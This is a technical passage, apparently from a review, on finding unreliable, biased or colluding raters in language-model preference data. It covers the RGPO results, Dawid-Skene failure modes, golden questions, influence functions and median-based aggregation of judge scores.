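Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on two sets of human comparisons. MultiPref contains 10,461 pairs, with about four labels per pair, labelled by the same 227 people whose comparisons Cao and colleagues used. The part of HelpSteer2 that records disagreements contains 11,824 pairs, with up to six labels each. They trained two chatbots, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with three methods that learn directly from comparisons (DPO, SimPO and IPO). The baseline counted every annotator's vote equally.

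The table gives win rates in percent, before and after adding RGPO. AlpacaEval 2 figures are adjusted for answer length, and Arena-Hard has 500 difficult questions.

| Data and chatbot | Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, Llama | DPO | 35.6 → 38.3 | 43.7 → 46.6 |
| | SimPO | 60.5 → 63.3 | 36.1 → 37.6 |
| | IPO | 42.0 → 42.9 | 51.9 → 53.1 |
| MultiPref, Qwen | DPO | 50.8 → 52.0 | 78.2 → 77.1 |
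| | SimPO | 73.1 → 80.1 | 82.8 → 85.2 |
| | IPO | 54.6 → 55.8 | 81.3 → 80.9 |
| HelpSteer2, Llama | DPO | 28.8 → 31.8 | 35.0 → 36.7 |
| | SimPO | 28.6 → 40.3 | 6.1 → 26.1 |
| | IPO | 38.7 → 38.8 | 40.0 → 41.8 |
| HelpSteer2, Qwen | DPO | 44.3 → 46.4 | 74.8 → 76.9 |
| | SimPO | 31.0 → 38.5 | 56.7 → 64.9 |
| | IPO | 47.6 → 48.2 | 76.4 → 78.5 |

Including the unadjusted AlpacaEval scores, RGPO raised 32 of 36 figures and lowered four, all for Qwen and by 0.4 to 1.1 points. Fifteen of the gains were statistically significant, and ten of those came with SimPO. Without RGPO, SimPO training on HelpSteer2 reduced Llama's unadjusted win rate to 12.3%, from 31.6% before any training, so part of the improvement comes from correcting the failures of a fragile training method. With DPO on MultiPref, Llama gained 2.8 points on the length-adjusted score, less than the 4.4 that Cao and colleagues reported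 for the same annotators and base model, though the two teams trained differently.

RGPO also infers more ties than an equal vote does, with 29% of pairs tied instead of 12% on MultiPref and 32% instead of 12% on HelpSteer2. Both versions discard ties, so RGPO trained on 7,424 MultiPref pairs, 19% fewer than the baseline's 9,177. Training also took about 19% less time. The smaller dataset accounts for nearly all of that saving, though Huang and colleagues credit the cleaner signal.

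Discarding doubtful pairs may also explain the better win rates, even without knowing which raters are reliable. Huang and colleagues tried a simpler filter, dropping labels whose annotators had reported low confidence, and it raised Llama's length-adjusted win rate by only 0.5 points. But this filter was much milder, removing just 4% of the individual labels. A fairer comparison would drop the 19% of pairs with the closest votes. The team also tested the two halves of its method separately. Inferring the labels without the consistency weights gave a gain of 1.9 points, while the consistency weights alone, which are the flawed half, gave 0.2.

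None of this shows that RGPO catches trolls, because Huang and colleagues planted none and nobody knows which annotators were unreliable. On MultiPref, the average reliability was 0.65, and most annotators scored between 0.5 and 0.8. A few scored below 0.4, but the team found that these were mainly people who had labelled very few pairs. Even when the correct answers are known, someone who is right 80% of the time has a 6% chance of getting at most two out of five right. Judging whether a low score suggests sabotage therefore requires knowing how many pairs the annotator labelled.

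The HelpSteer2 scores, from 0.48 to 0.70, describe six positions in the list of annotations, not individual people. The dataset has no annotator identities, so Huang and colleagues treated everyone listed first for a pair as one rater, everyone listed second as another, and so on. They found consistent differences between the positions, but a developer could not use those differences to remove individual annotators.

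### Four ways to get the wrong answer

The most serious failure is an ambiguity that also affects a single flip rate estimated from comparisons. With two possible answers, replacing every reliability p with 1 − p and swapping every inferred answer gives a mirrored solution that fits the labels equally well. In the three-rater example, C could be right 90% of the time and A and B only 20%. Gao and Zhou choose between the two solutions by assuming that the average rater is right more than half the time.

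That assumption can fail even when most raters are honest. Suppose 60 honest raters are right 70% of the time and 40 inverted raters are right 10% of the time. Their average accuracy is 46%, so the method picks the mirrored version and gives the trolls the best scores. A majority of random guessers would do far less harm, because they pull the average towards 50% but not below it. A few test items with trusted answers would also show which version is right.

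Saboteurs who act separately are easier to handle than that example may suggest. The simulations in *Confident in the Crowd* (2021) added a growing number of adversaries to a pool of 40 ordinary workers and 5 experts. A maximum-likelihood method kept its accuracy until adversaries made up about 35% of the pool, although results varied more from run to run. A weighted majority vote did worst of the five methods and fell below a plain majority vote at about 30% adversaries.

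Colluding raters are harder to handle because the first step multiplies the raters' probabilities together, which is correct only if they make their mistakes independently. Traganitis and Giannakis (2021), in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, simulated 60 raters who each labelled about a fifth of 5,000 items. In one test, the colluders all gave the same wrong label on half of the items and the correct label on the rest. As the number of colluders grew, Dawid-Skene's accuracy dropped quickly to 50%, while majority voting's declined more slowly. This is probably because colluders agree with one another perfectly and so appear to be the best raters in the pool. The inferred answers then match theirs on every item, including the half they mislabelled. When the colluders labelled the other half like ordinary, fallible raters, Dawid-Skene stayed accurate until they made up about 20% of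 the pool.

Traganitis and Giannakis's own method sorts raters into two groups by how often each pair agrees. It identified colluders well when they were numerous or corrupted many items, but missed them when they corrupted few items. To tell which group is honest, the method needs either an honest majority or one rater the developer trusts. With a trusted rater, it could handle colluders who outnumbered everyone else.

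Personas could produce the same pattern without colluding, since one language model often plays all of them. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) lists reasons to expect judges to share mistakes: overlapping training text, similar architectures, reused prompts and common failures such as needless refusals. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that seven judges from seven model families carried about as much information as two independent ones, and that Dawid-Skene did worse than a majority vote on one of four datasets. These judges played no personas, but giving one model different biographies is unlikely to make raters more independent than using different models does.

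The method also goes wrong when there is no single correct answer. Suppose ten of fourteen personas like short answers and four like long ones. On pairs that differ mainly in length, the four would look like inverted raters even though they had made no mistake, and their votes for the long answer would count as further evidence for the short one. Huang and colleagues describe their hidden label as a statistical summary of varied opinions, not an objective truth, but the formulas still use it as the truth. When four MultiPref annotators split evenly over two lists of ways to keep food warm, RGPO still labeled one list as better and gave the pair a low weight.

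Dawid-Skene can also fail when raters differ in expertise. Gao and Zhou describe a pool in which half the raters are right 80% of the time on common questions and guess on rare ones, while the other half do the reverse. Dawid-Skene estimates reliability mainly from the common questions, so it gives the first half more weight even on the rare questions, where they are guessing, and does worse than a majority vote. Estimating a single reliability for each persona would fail in the same way if a few medical questions were mixed with thousands about cooking and laundry. It would also hide a targeted bias.

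Dawid-Skene is also harder to apply to scores because it sorts items into classes. Each step of a scale from 0 to 10 would be its own class, so each persona's matrix would have 110 free entries. *AGORA* (2026), which studies panels of judges, proves that if quality varies continuously, the class model leaves some error that more items cannot remove. RGPO avoids the large matrices by keeping only which answer a rater scored higher.

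### Building overlap into a persona panel

These estimates require raters to label some of the same items. With only one label per item, the labels reveal nothing about a rater's reliability. If both answers are equally likely to be better, a rater with reliability p picks answer 1 with probability ½p + ½(1 − p), which is one half for any p.

Two raters are still too few. They supply one number, the rate at which they agree, and there are two reliabilities to find. The 68% agreement between A and B could come from two raters who are each right 80% of the time, or from a perfect rater and one who is right 68% of the time. A third rater makes the problem solvable. When two raters err independently,

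2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

The left side is 0.36 for A and B, and −0.48 for C paired with either of them. Multiplying the two equations that involve C and dividing by the third gives (2p_C − 1)² = 0.48²/0.36 = 0.64. So C is right either 10% or 90% of the time, which is the mirror problem again.

No version of this method could have found the corrupted personas in the main set-up of Sprejer and colleagues, because only one persona scored each answer. Their variant with averaged labels had the necessary overlap. A developer who keeps that variant's fourteen scores per answer separate, and records which persona gave each one, has all the data the method needs.

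Rating all 2,000 answers fourteen times takes 28,000 ratings instead of 2,000, but a partial overlap would do. Two designs show the choice:

| Design | Ratings | Answers shared by any two personas |
|---|---|---|
| One random persona per answer | 2,000 | 0 |
| Three personas per answer, in rotating trios | 6,000 | about 66 |
| All fourteen on 200 answers, one on each of the rest | 4,600 | 200 |

Measuring the personas takes fewer ratings with the common block of 200, but the rotating trios are better for correcting individual labels because every answer gets three votes. In either design the personas should rate two answers to each question, which doubles the number of ratings but allows each pair of scores to be treated as a comparison. These comparisons would reveal an inverted or erratic persona, but a persona that merely adds two points to every score would be detectable only from its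 mean score. The common block should also include enough lists, medical questions and other suspect features to reveal a targeted bias.

Asking the same persona again is no substitute for asking another one, because an inverted persona repeats its error.

When overlap is impossible, a trained model can take the place of the missing raters, as in the method of Cao and colleagues. Unlike Huang and colleagues, they tested their method with planted errors. They made copies of UltraFeedback for one or two imaginary annotators, flipped a growing share of the labels, and used GPT-4o's judgments as the standard. The estimated reliabilities stayed close to the true ones, and in the test with two annotators, the estimate fell for the noisy annotator but not for the clean one. The planted errors were random, so the experiment does not show what would happen with a persona that misjudges only lists.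 A developer could run the same test on fourteen personas without a new method, by having them all label a common block and deliberately reversing one persona's labels.

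## Finding biased labels with a small trusted set

When raters check one another, a mistake that most of them share looks like the right answer. A developer can guard against this by collecting a small set of items with labels from a trusted source. The developer can use these items to test raters directly and to help find wrong labels in the raters' existing data.

### Golden questions

A golden question is an item with a known answer that a developer mixes in with a rater's ordinary work. The developer can estimate the rater's reliability from the share of golden questions the rater gets right, even if no two raters label the same items.

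Suppose a developer wants to keep raters who are right 80% of the time and reject those who are right 60% of the time. Some bad raters will pass by luck and some good ones will fail. If both error rates should be the same, the number of questions needed is roughly

n = z² × (√(0.6 × 0.4) + √(0.8 × 0.2))² / (0.8 − 0.6)²

where z is 1.645 for error rates of 5% and 2.326 for 1%. This gives 54 and 107 questions. The table shows exact error rates for some round numbers.

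| Golden questions | Pass mark | 60% rater passes | 80% rater fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 17% | 32% |
| 20 | 15 | 13% | 20% |
| 50 | 36 | 5% | 6% |
| 100 | 71 | 1.5% | 1.1% |

A test used on a whole panel needs a lower error rate than one used on a single rater. If fourteen personas each answer correctly 80% of the time, there is a 58% chance that at least one fails the 50-question test, and a 15% chance with 100 questions. Inverted raters are much easier to catch. On ten questions, a rater who is right only 20% of the time has a 0.6% chance of getting at least six right, while a rater who is right 80% of the time has only a 3% chance of getting fewer than six.

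To catch a targeted bias, such as always rejecting lists, the developer needs golden questions in which the list is clearly the better answer.

Test scores also do not always predict performance on the real task. In *Knowing Your Annotator* (2023), people took two tests with known answers and then rated how engaging 30 videos were. The tests correctly identified all ten crowdworkers as unreliable, but classified only six of the ten experts correctly.

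### Close calls and clear answers

Golden questions work badly when people disagree about the answer. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, describe a human annotator by an attentiveness η, as Cai and Li do. If a share p of people prefer answer A, and an expert checker prefers it with probability q, the annotator and the expert agree with probability

½ + 2η(p − ½)(q − ½)

When p and q are both 95%, a careful annotator (η = 1) agrees with the expert 90.5% of the time, and a test with 5% error rates takes about ten questions to distinguish this annotator from one who answers at random. When p and q are both 65%, agreement falls to 54.5%, and the same test takes about 1,300 questions.

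Liu, Wang and colleagues also calculated the best that any checking rule could do on real preference data. A company would have to check 100 to 500 labels per annotator on three datasets with many close calls, but far fewer on a fourth with clearer preferences. They propose having annotators label some items twice and measuring how often they give the same answer, which works even when the public is divided. But this check detects only carelessness, since inverted raters also give consistent answers.

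The alternative is to choose golden questions with clear answers. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses a trained reward model to pick the pairs it is most certain about. On most of six preference datasets, the model agreed with the existing label for over 90% of the tenth of pairs it was most certain about. But a reward model that overrates lists could supply golden questions whose answers overrate them too. The most certain pairs are also the easiest, so a rater with a mild bias would probably pass.

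To test golden questions, Liu, Cai and colleagues paid 90 people to say which of two answers was safer. Each person judged nine pairs, two of which were checks, and earned a bonus for getting both checks right. Half the people got golden questions that looked like ordinary pairs, while the other half got checks containing an instruction such as "Please select Response 1". With golden questions, people who passed scored 92.2% on the other seven pairs and those who failed scored 81.1%, a gap of 11 points. With instructions, the scores were 90.3% and 83.3%, a gap of 7 points. The difference between these gaps could easily be chance, since its standard error is at least 4.8 points with only seven pairs per person.

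Both papers also study how to pay annotators when the company sees only the results of n checks. The company then earns less than it would if it could observe the quality of the work directly. This shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) with a pass-or-fail bonus, and in proportion to 1/n when pay depends on the average score. Raising the number of checks from 100 to 10,000 therefore cuts the shortfall 14-fold with a bonus and 100-fold with pay by score. The bonus does worse because a more accurate test lets annotators reduce their effort until their work is closer to the pass mark. Personas are not paid, so only the results on measurement apply to them.

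### Tracing harm to single labels

Golden questions can show that a rater is unreliable, but not which of the rater's existing labels did harm. Influence functions, a tool from the statistics of the 1970s, address this second problem. They estimate how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more, without retraining it. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied them to reward models. The influence of label i is

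Iᵢ = −∇L(trusted)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

- ∇ℓᵢ is the gradient of the reward model's loss on label i. It points in the direction that makes the label look less likely. Training on the label pushes the model the opposite way, which accounts for the minus sign.
- H is the Hessian, which measures how sharply the total training loss curves in each direction. Where many labels already hold the model in place, the curve is steep and one more label moves it little. Where few labels are relevant, the curve is flat and one label can move it a long way.
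- ∇L(trusted) is the gradient of the loss on the trusted examples. It shows whether the resulting change makes the model better or worse at predicting them.

A positive result means that extra weight on the label would raise the trusted loss, so the developer flags labels with high scores.

A reward model might have only one parameter, a bonus for numbered lists. As in the earlier example, 20% of raters always choose the list and the rest split evenly, so 60% of labels favour it and the bonus is 0.41. The trusted examples split evenly. A vote for the list has a gradient of −0.4, and a vote for prose has a gradient of +0.6. H is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and the average trusted gradient is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. A vote for the list scores −0.1 × (1/0.24) × (−0.4) = +0.17, and a vote for prose scores −0.25.

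The method flags votes for lists, as it should, but two thirds of those votes come from honest raters. An influence score measures which way a label pushes the model, not whether the rater was sincere.

### Making the calculation affordable

A real reward model has far more parameters. Min and colleagues adjusted about 42 million when they trained Llama-3-8B, so the Hessian would have nearly two quadrillion entries. They therefore used DataInf, an existing approximation that replaces the inverse Hessian with an average of simple terms. The calculation then needs only dot products between gradients, which are found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

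The gradients still take up 160 megabytes per label, or 15.6 terabytes for 100,000 labels. Min and colleagues therefore compressed each one. They shuffled its entries, multiplied each by +1 or −1 at random, divided them into 65,536 bins and kept only the sum of each bin, using the same shuffle and signs for every gradient. In the dot product of two compressed gradients, the products of matching entries are unchanged because their signs cancel, while the products of unmatched entries have random signs and average out to about zero. The result is therefore close to the dot product of the original gradients.

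Compressing the gradients took 11.1 hours and reduced the storage for 100,000 labels to 24.4 gigabytes. Computing the influence scores then took 92 seconds. DataInf without compression took 28.8 hours and detected biased labels about equally well. A developer can also reuse the compressed gradients with a new trusted set to look for another bias.

### Detecting votes for length and flattery

Min and colleagues tested the method on 15,000 human comparisons from HH-RLHF, the dataset in which Wu swapped labels. In the length test, they relabelled 20% of the comparisons so that the longer answer always won, which flipped 6.56% of all labels. The result resembles a dataset in which a fifth of the raters always choose the longer answer. In the flattery test, they used two language models to score the answers for flattery, then flipped 4.17% of labels to favour the more flattering answer.

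The trusted set for length contained 2,629 comparisons in which annotators preferred the shorter answer. The set for flattery contained 171 comparisons in which they preferred the less flattering answer.

The main measure of detection is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen flipped label scores higher than a randomly chosen unflipped one. Random guessing gives 0.5. The table also shows the share of unflipped labels that each method correctly leaves unflagged when its threshold is set to catch 80% of the flipped ones.

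| Method | Length: AUC | Length: unflipped labels spared | Flattery: AUC | Flattery: unflipped labels spared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.800 | 66% | 0.711 | 49% |
| Reward model's confidence in the label | 0.616 | 36% | 0.585 | 30% |
| Reward model's uncertainty (entropy) | 0.589 | 33% | 0.533 | 28% |
| Distance from the trusted set (Mahalanobis) | 0.576 | 28% | 0.560 | 24% |
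| Distance from the nearest trusted examples | 0.582 | 30% | 0.533 | 23% |

The two distance methods compare the model's internal activations on training and trusted examples. Min and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro which answer was more helpful and flagged labels that contradicted the models' choices. At the same rate of false alarms, influence functions beat GPT-4o by 5.3% on length and 14.8% on flattery, and Gemini by 25.6% and 11.9%. Both models date from 2024, so a current model may do better.

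Influence functions outperformed the other methods in every comparison, but they produced many false alarms. The length test had about 984 flipped labels. Catching 80% of them means flagging about 787 flipped labels and 4,700 others, together more than a third of the dataset. Only one flagged label in seven would be a planted error, and in the flattery test about one in sixteen.

The much simpler rule of flagging every vote for the longer answer would also have beaten the other methods on length bias. It catches all the flipped labels but, judging by the paper's counts, also flags between 61% and 72% of the rest, for an AUC of 0.64 to 0.70. Only the improvement from there to 0.80 requires more than comparing lengths.

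Some of the false alarms may be errors in the original data. To find out, Min and colleagues trained a reward model on the unaltered labels and had four people, two of them from the research team, judge the 100 labels with the highest influence scores without seeing the original choices.

| Labels judged | Mislabelled | Correct | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 highest scores, length | 47 | 38 | 15 |
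| 100 at random, length | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| 100 highest scores, flattery | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| 100 at random, flattery | 33 | 59 | 8 |

The length scores more than tripled the rate of finding errors compared with choosing labels at random. The flattery scores raised it by only two thirds, because the judges disagreed with a third of the randomly chosen labels. In both tests, more than a third of the flagged labels were correct, so a developer should have people review flagged labels before deleting or reversing them.

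### What happened after correction

Min and colleagues then reversed the labels with the highest influence scores and retrained the reward model. In the length test, its accuracy on pairs where people preferred the shorter answer rose from 49.9% to 64.1%, compared with 58.5% for a model trained on the unaltered data. But on pairs where people preferred the longer answer, accuracy fell from 44.9% to 38.1%.

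Weighting the two groups by size gives an overall accuracy of 47.1% before the correction and 49.3% after, compared with 49.0% for the unaltered data. None of these models did better than guessing across the full set. Most of the apparent improvement came from a shift in preference from long answers to short ones.

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, scored about 8,500 human comparisons of short summaries against 100 randomly drawn trusted pairs. They did not plant errors or look for a particular bias. Removing the worst-scoring 10% of comparisons raised a small reward model's accuracy by 1.5%, which was not statistically significant. They had also left out the original posts to save computation, so the model could not tell whether a summary was accurate.

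The method looks stronger when the right answers are obvious. Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, relabelled 20% of handwritten nines as fours. At one threshold, the method caught almost 90% of the wrong labels and flagged only 0.4% of the correct ones. When they hid 20% of the positive diagnoses in a set of chest X-rays, the wrong labels again tended to score higher, but their scores overlapped much more with those of the correct labels. Labelling preferences between chatbot answers is probably more like diagnosing X-rays than reading digits.

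### Averaging the scores by persona

None of these experiments used influence functions to pick out a bad rater. A natural proposal is to average the scores of all the labels that a persona supplied:

persona score = (sum of Iᵢ over the persona's labels) / (number of labels)

Averaging a persona's scores over many labels could reveal a bias that single labels do not. If the scores of flipped and unflipped labels are normally distributed with equal variance, an AUC of 0.80 puts their means 1.2 standard deviations apart. In the length test, always choosing the longer answer made about a third of the affected labels wrong, so a persona with that habit would average about 0.4 standard deviations too high. With 100 labels, the standard error of that average is 0.1 standard deviations, so the persona should stand out clearly if the scores are independent and honest personas have similar averages.

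The closest published test, in *Data Distribution Valuation Using Generalized Bayesian Inference* (2026), compared three image annotators against a small reference set. It used a different score for each label and averaged the scores by annotator. According to the paper, methods that score single examples are poorly suited to judging a whole source of data.

Min and colleagues used influence scores to diagnose one rater. They simulated a non-expert who gave the wrong weights to correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and compared this rater's labels with 432 from a simulated expert. They examined which qualities distinguished the harmful labels from the helpful ones and used the differences to infer better weights, which raised the non-expert's agreement with the expert by 15.8%. A developer could use the same procedure to learn what a suspicious persona overvalues. But the non-expert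 supplied all the training labels, so the experiment did not test whether the method can find one bad rater among many.

For a simulated panel, golden questions are usually simpler. Giving 100 of them to each of fourteen personas takes 1,400 short calls to a language model and requires no gradient computation. Influence functions are more useful when the developer has inherited a dataset and can no longer question its personas, or wants to correct individual labels.

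### The trusted set decides what counts as bias

A trusted set can be small. Min and colleagues found that detection stopped improving at about 50 examples for length and 100 for flattery. But the examples must resemble the training data. When the team replaced the length set with 145 comparisons from HelpSteer2, which has more varied questions and answers from a newer model, the AUC fell from 0.800 to 0.620.

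The trusted set must also contain examples that the bias gets wrong. Min and colleagues repeated the length test with the same training labels but a trusted set in which people had preferred the longer answer. The AUC dropped to 0.202, far worse than guessing, because the method tended to flag votes for shorter answers instead of the flipped votes.

The one-parameter example shows how this could mislead a developer who averages scores by persona. The table gives the average scores of three personas on pairs in which one response is a list and the other is prose. A positive score marks the persona as harmful.

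| Persona | Evenly split trusted set | Prose always better | List always better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always chooses the list | +0.17 | +1.00 | −0.67 |
| Honest, chooses each half the time | −0.04 | −0.25 | +0.17 |
| Always chooses prose | −0.25 | −1.50 | +1.00 |

With the evenly split set, the persona that always chooses prose looks like the best of the three because its labels happen to offset the bias in the rest of the data, but it is as biased as the persona that always chooses lists. Scoring the personas separately on both one-sided sets would expose both biases, since each biased persona scores +1.00 on one of them. A developer who uses only one of these sets will detect one bias but favor the persona with the opposite bias.

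This remedy works only for biases that the developer has thought of. A variant called self-influence needs no trusted set, but it finds only labels that are inconsistent with the rest. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) tests this variant on randomly mislabelled data.

The trusted labels may also be wrong. Min and colleagues selected their trusted sets from the existing human labels in the same collection, and their judges rejected 13 of 100 randomly chosen labels in the length data. A developer could have several people relabel the trusted pairs and keep only the pairs they agree on.

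The people who label a trusted set can agree with one another without sharing everyone's taste. In the panel of Sprejer and colleagues, using a trusted set that reflects the chief executive's taste could cause the novelist's honest votes to be marked as harmful, and vice versa.

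## Replacing the average with a median when some raters are corrupted

A developer can also keep every rater and change the rule that combines their scores, so that a few bad raters have little effect, whichever ones they are.

### One bad score among five

In 1964 the statistician Peter Huber described contaminated data as a mixture. In his model, the distribution of each score is

(1 − ε)P + εQ

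where ε is the contamination rate, P is the distribution of honest scores, which centre on the right value, and Q can be any distribution at all. The developer knows neither Q nor which scores came from it.

Suppose five personas score the list of stain-removal tips 7, 8, 8, 8 and 9, so the mean and median are both 8. If the persona that gave the 9 becomes a troll and reports 0, the mean falls to 6.2 and the median stays at 8. If it reported 900, the mean would rise to 186.2 and the median would still be 8. One corrupted score out of N can therefore push the mean arbitrarily far, so the mean's breakdown point is 1/N. Pushing the median of five scores arbitrarily far takes three corrupted scores, and for large panels the median's breakdown point is one half.

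Because scores are limited to a scale from 0 to 10, one persona in five can move the mean by at most 2 points. The median also moves a little, because low scores from trolls shift the middle position toward the lower honest scores.

The next table gives a rough calculation for a large panel rating an answer whose average honest score is 8. It assumes that honest scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, which matches the earlier estimate of honest disagreement among the fourteen personas (17% of a variance of 7.1).

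| Share of corrupted personas | Inverted: mean moves | Inverted: median moves | Two points too high: mean moves | Two points too high: median moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.14 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 0.35 | 0.4 | 0.31 |
| 30% | 1.8 | 0.62 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| 40% | 2.4 | 1.06 | 0.8 | 0.74 |

The median removes more than half of the harm from inverted personas. It does little about a two-point bias, because the biased scores fall among the honest ones. The corruptions that Sprejer and colleagues tested were all this mild, so a median would probably not have helped them much.

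A median also needs several scores for the same answer. If only one persona rates each answer, the developer can get a similar effect by training the model to minimise absolute errors instead of squared ones. The model's best prediction is then the median label for similar answers rather than the mean.

### The geometric median

Judges often score several qualities at once, so each judge's report is a point in a space with one axis per quality. The usual way to combine such a panel is to average the points. At Amazon, Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *ROPOLL*, propose using the geometric median instead. It is the point z that makes the sum of the distances to the judges' points

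|z − y₁| + |z − y₂| + … + |z − y_N|

as small as possible. With squared distances, the same rule would give the mean.

No formula gives the geometric median directly when there are two or more qualities, but a short loop finds it. The loop starts from the mean and repeats two steps until the estimate stops moving. It weights each judge by one divided by the distance between that judge's point and the current estimate, then takes the weighted average as the next estimate. A small minimum distance prevents division by zero when the estimate lands on a judge's point. The loop takes microseconds, compared with seconds for a call to a judge.

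Acharya and colleagues illustrate the idea with two qualities scored from 0 to 5. The right scores are (2.5, 2.5), and a corrupted judge reports (0, 5). Both numbers are ordinary scores, but the pair is 3.54 points from the right one. If two honest judges report (2, 2) and (3, 3), the loop runs as follows.

| Step | Estimate | Weight of the corrupted judge |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (1.67, 3.33) | 33% |
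| 1 | (1.94, 3.06) | 23% |
| 2 | (2.09, 2.91) | 16% |
| 3 | (2.17, 2.83) | 13% |
| Eventually | (2.21, 2.79) | 12% |

The mean is 1.18 points from the truth, and the geometric median is 0.41 points away. Taking an ordinary median for each quality separately gives (2, 3), which is 0.71 points away. This is much better than the mean, but it combines one honest judge's lower score with the other's higher score, and the result is shifted towards the corrupted pair's scores.

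The geometric median has a breakdown point of one half. A more precise result bounds its error. If at least a share 1 − ε of the judges are within a distance r of the truth, the geometric median is no further from it than

r × (1 − ε) / √(1 − 2ε)

whatever the other judges report. With 30% of judges corrupted, this is 1.11r. It rises to 1.34r at 40% and 1.74r at 45%, and has no limit as ε approaches one half. Unlike the trained aggregators that learned to undo distorted judge scores, the geometric median needs no labels, but it cannot correct a distortion that most judges share.

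### Tests with thirteen judges

Acharya and colleagues collected scores from 13 judges with 4 billion to 675 billion parameters, none of which played a persona. They used 1,000 examples from HelpSteer2, where people had rated five qualities from 0 to 4, and 1,000 from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 had rated four qualities from 1 to 5. They also used 100 human preferences from HelpSteer3, each a single number from −4 to 4. The researchers formed four panels of three judges, replaced 0% to 50% of the individual scores with corrupted ones, and measured the root mean squared error relative to the reference scores.

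The geometric median improved most on the mean when corrupted scores could lie far outside the scale. With 40% of HelpSteer2 scores corrupted, the mean had an error of about 4,951 and the geometric median about 9.2, a 540-fold improvement. Neither result is usable, because two valid sets of five scores from 0 to 4 can be at most 8.9 points apart. A developer who rejected impossible scores would do better than both.

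A more realistic form of corruption replaced each quality's score with either the lowest or the highest score, chosen at random. At a corruption rate of 30% on HelpSteer2, a panel of judges totaling 38 billion parameters had an error of 1.18 with the geometric median and about 1.45 with the mean. The largest single judge, corrupted at the same rate, had an error of 1.55.

The two rules performed about equally well when corrupted judges inverted their scores or gave zero for everything, with a gap of at most about 0.3 in either direction. The abstract nevertheless reports that RoPoLL beats the mean on every biased type of corruption.

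The mean did better in two cases. With no corruption, the geometric median's error was typically about 1% higher than the mean's, and at most 6.4% higher. In a separate control, the researchers replaced judges' scores with the reference score plus random noise. All the rules became more accurate as more scores were replaced, because the noisy scores were closer to the reference than the judges' own. The mean was slightly more accurate than the other rules, since averaging is the best way to cancel unbiased noise.

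Real judges fail badly enough to justify the median more often on some tasks than on others. The researchers' software recorded a zero when it could not read a judge's reply. This happened with 0.6% of replies on HelpSteer2 and 3.4% on HelpSteer3, where 33% of the smallest judge's replies were unreadable. A developer can spot such failures and ask the judge again. The judges' lasting biases on UltraFeedback were much milder, with no judge's average more than 0.9 points from the reference on any quality. A median offers less protection against errors this small.

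### Why three judges are too few

If two of three judges report (0, 5), the geometric median is (0, 5) whatever the third reports, so two corrupted judges can determine the result. In these tests, each judge's score was corrupted independently, so a panel could have a corrupted majority on some answers even when the overall rate was well below one half. At a rate of 30%, at least two of the three scores are corrupted for 22% of answers.

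A simple calculation shows how this could cancel the median's advantage against inverted scores. Suppose honest judges are exactly right and all corrupted scores land on the same wrong point, a distance D away. The geometric median has no error with one corrupted judge out of three, but is off by D with two or three. The mean is off by a third of D with one corrupted judge, two thirds with two, and all of D with three. At a corruption rate of 30%, the root mean squared error is 0.46D for the geometric median and 0.40D for the mean. The median is better only at rates below one in six. Random extreme scores do less damage because two corrupted judges rarely pick the same extremes.

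A median gives better protection when the same personas on a panel are always corrupt. If a panel of fourteen personas includes four trolls and all fourteen score every answer, the trolls are always a minority. But if three personas drawn at random score each answer, at least two of them will be trolls 18% of the time. A median over small groups therefore gives less protection than the overall contamination rate suggests.

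### Nine judges and two votes

A median limits the influence of a minority, but it does nothing about errors that most of the panel shares. Such errors also reduce the benefit of adding raters. Suppose each of N raters makes errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two raters have correlation γ. The variance of their average is

σ² × (1 + (N − 1)γ) / N

With independent raters it would be σ²/N. The panel is therefore as precise as a smaller panel of independent raters, with an effective size of

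N / (1 + (N − 1)γ)

However many raters the developer adds, the effective size stays below 1/γ.

| Raters | γ = 0.2 | γ = 0.4 | γ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 9 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 14 | 3.9 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| No limit | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.4 |

Acharya and colleagues found that their judges' scores had an average correlation of 0.49 on both HelpSteer sets and 0.71 on UltraFeedback. They chose panels of three because a fourth judge added almost nothing. However, their main theorem bounds the error only with a certain probability, which is low for panels this small. For three independent judges it is at most 31%, and for judges as correlated as theirs the formula gives no guarantee, as they acknowledge.

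In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli of Apple measured how many independent votes a panel of nine judges from seven model families was worth. In the main test, the judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer for each of 1,000 items. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel worth 2.18 independent votes.

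The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. If the judges had erred independently, it would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Even when the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

The result was similar when the judges compared chatbot answers from RewardBench, a task closer to preference rating. The panel's effective size was 1.99, and it was right 92.7% of the time, against 95.5% for the best single judge. Having the judges reason step by step on the original task made their errors more alike, and using judges from different companies helped little. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Weighting the judges by their accuracy, or estimating their error rates with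 the Dawid-Skene method, closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual and predicted accuracy.

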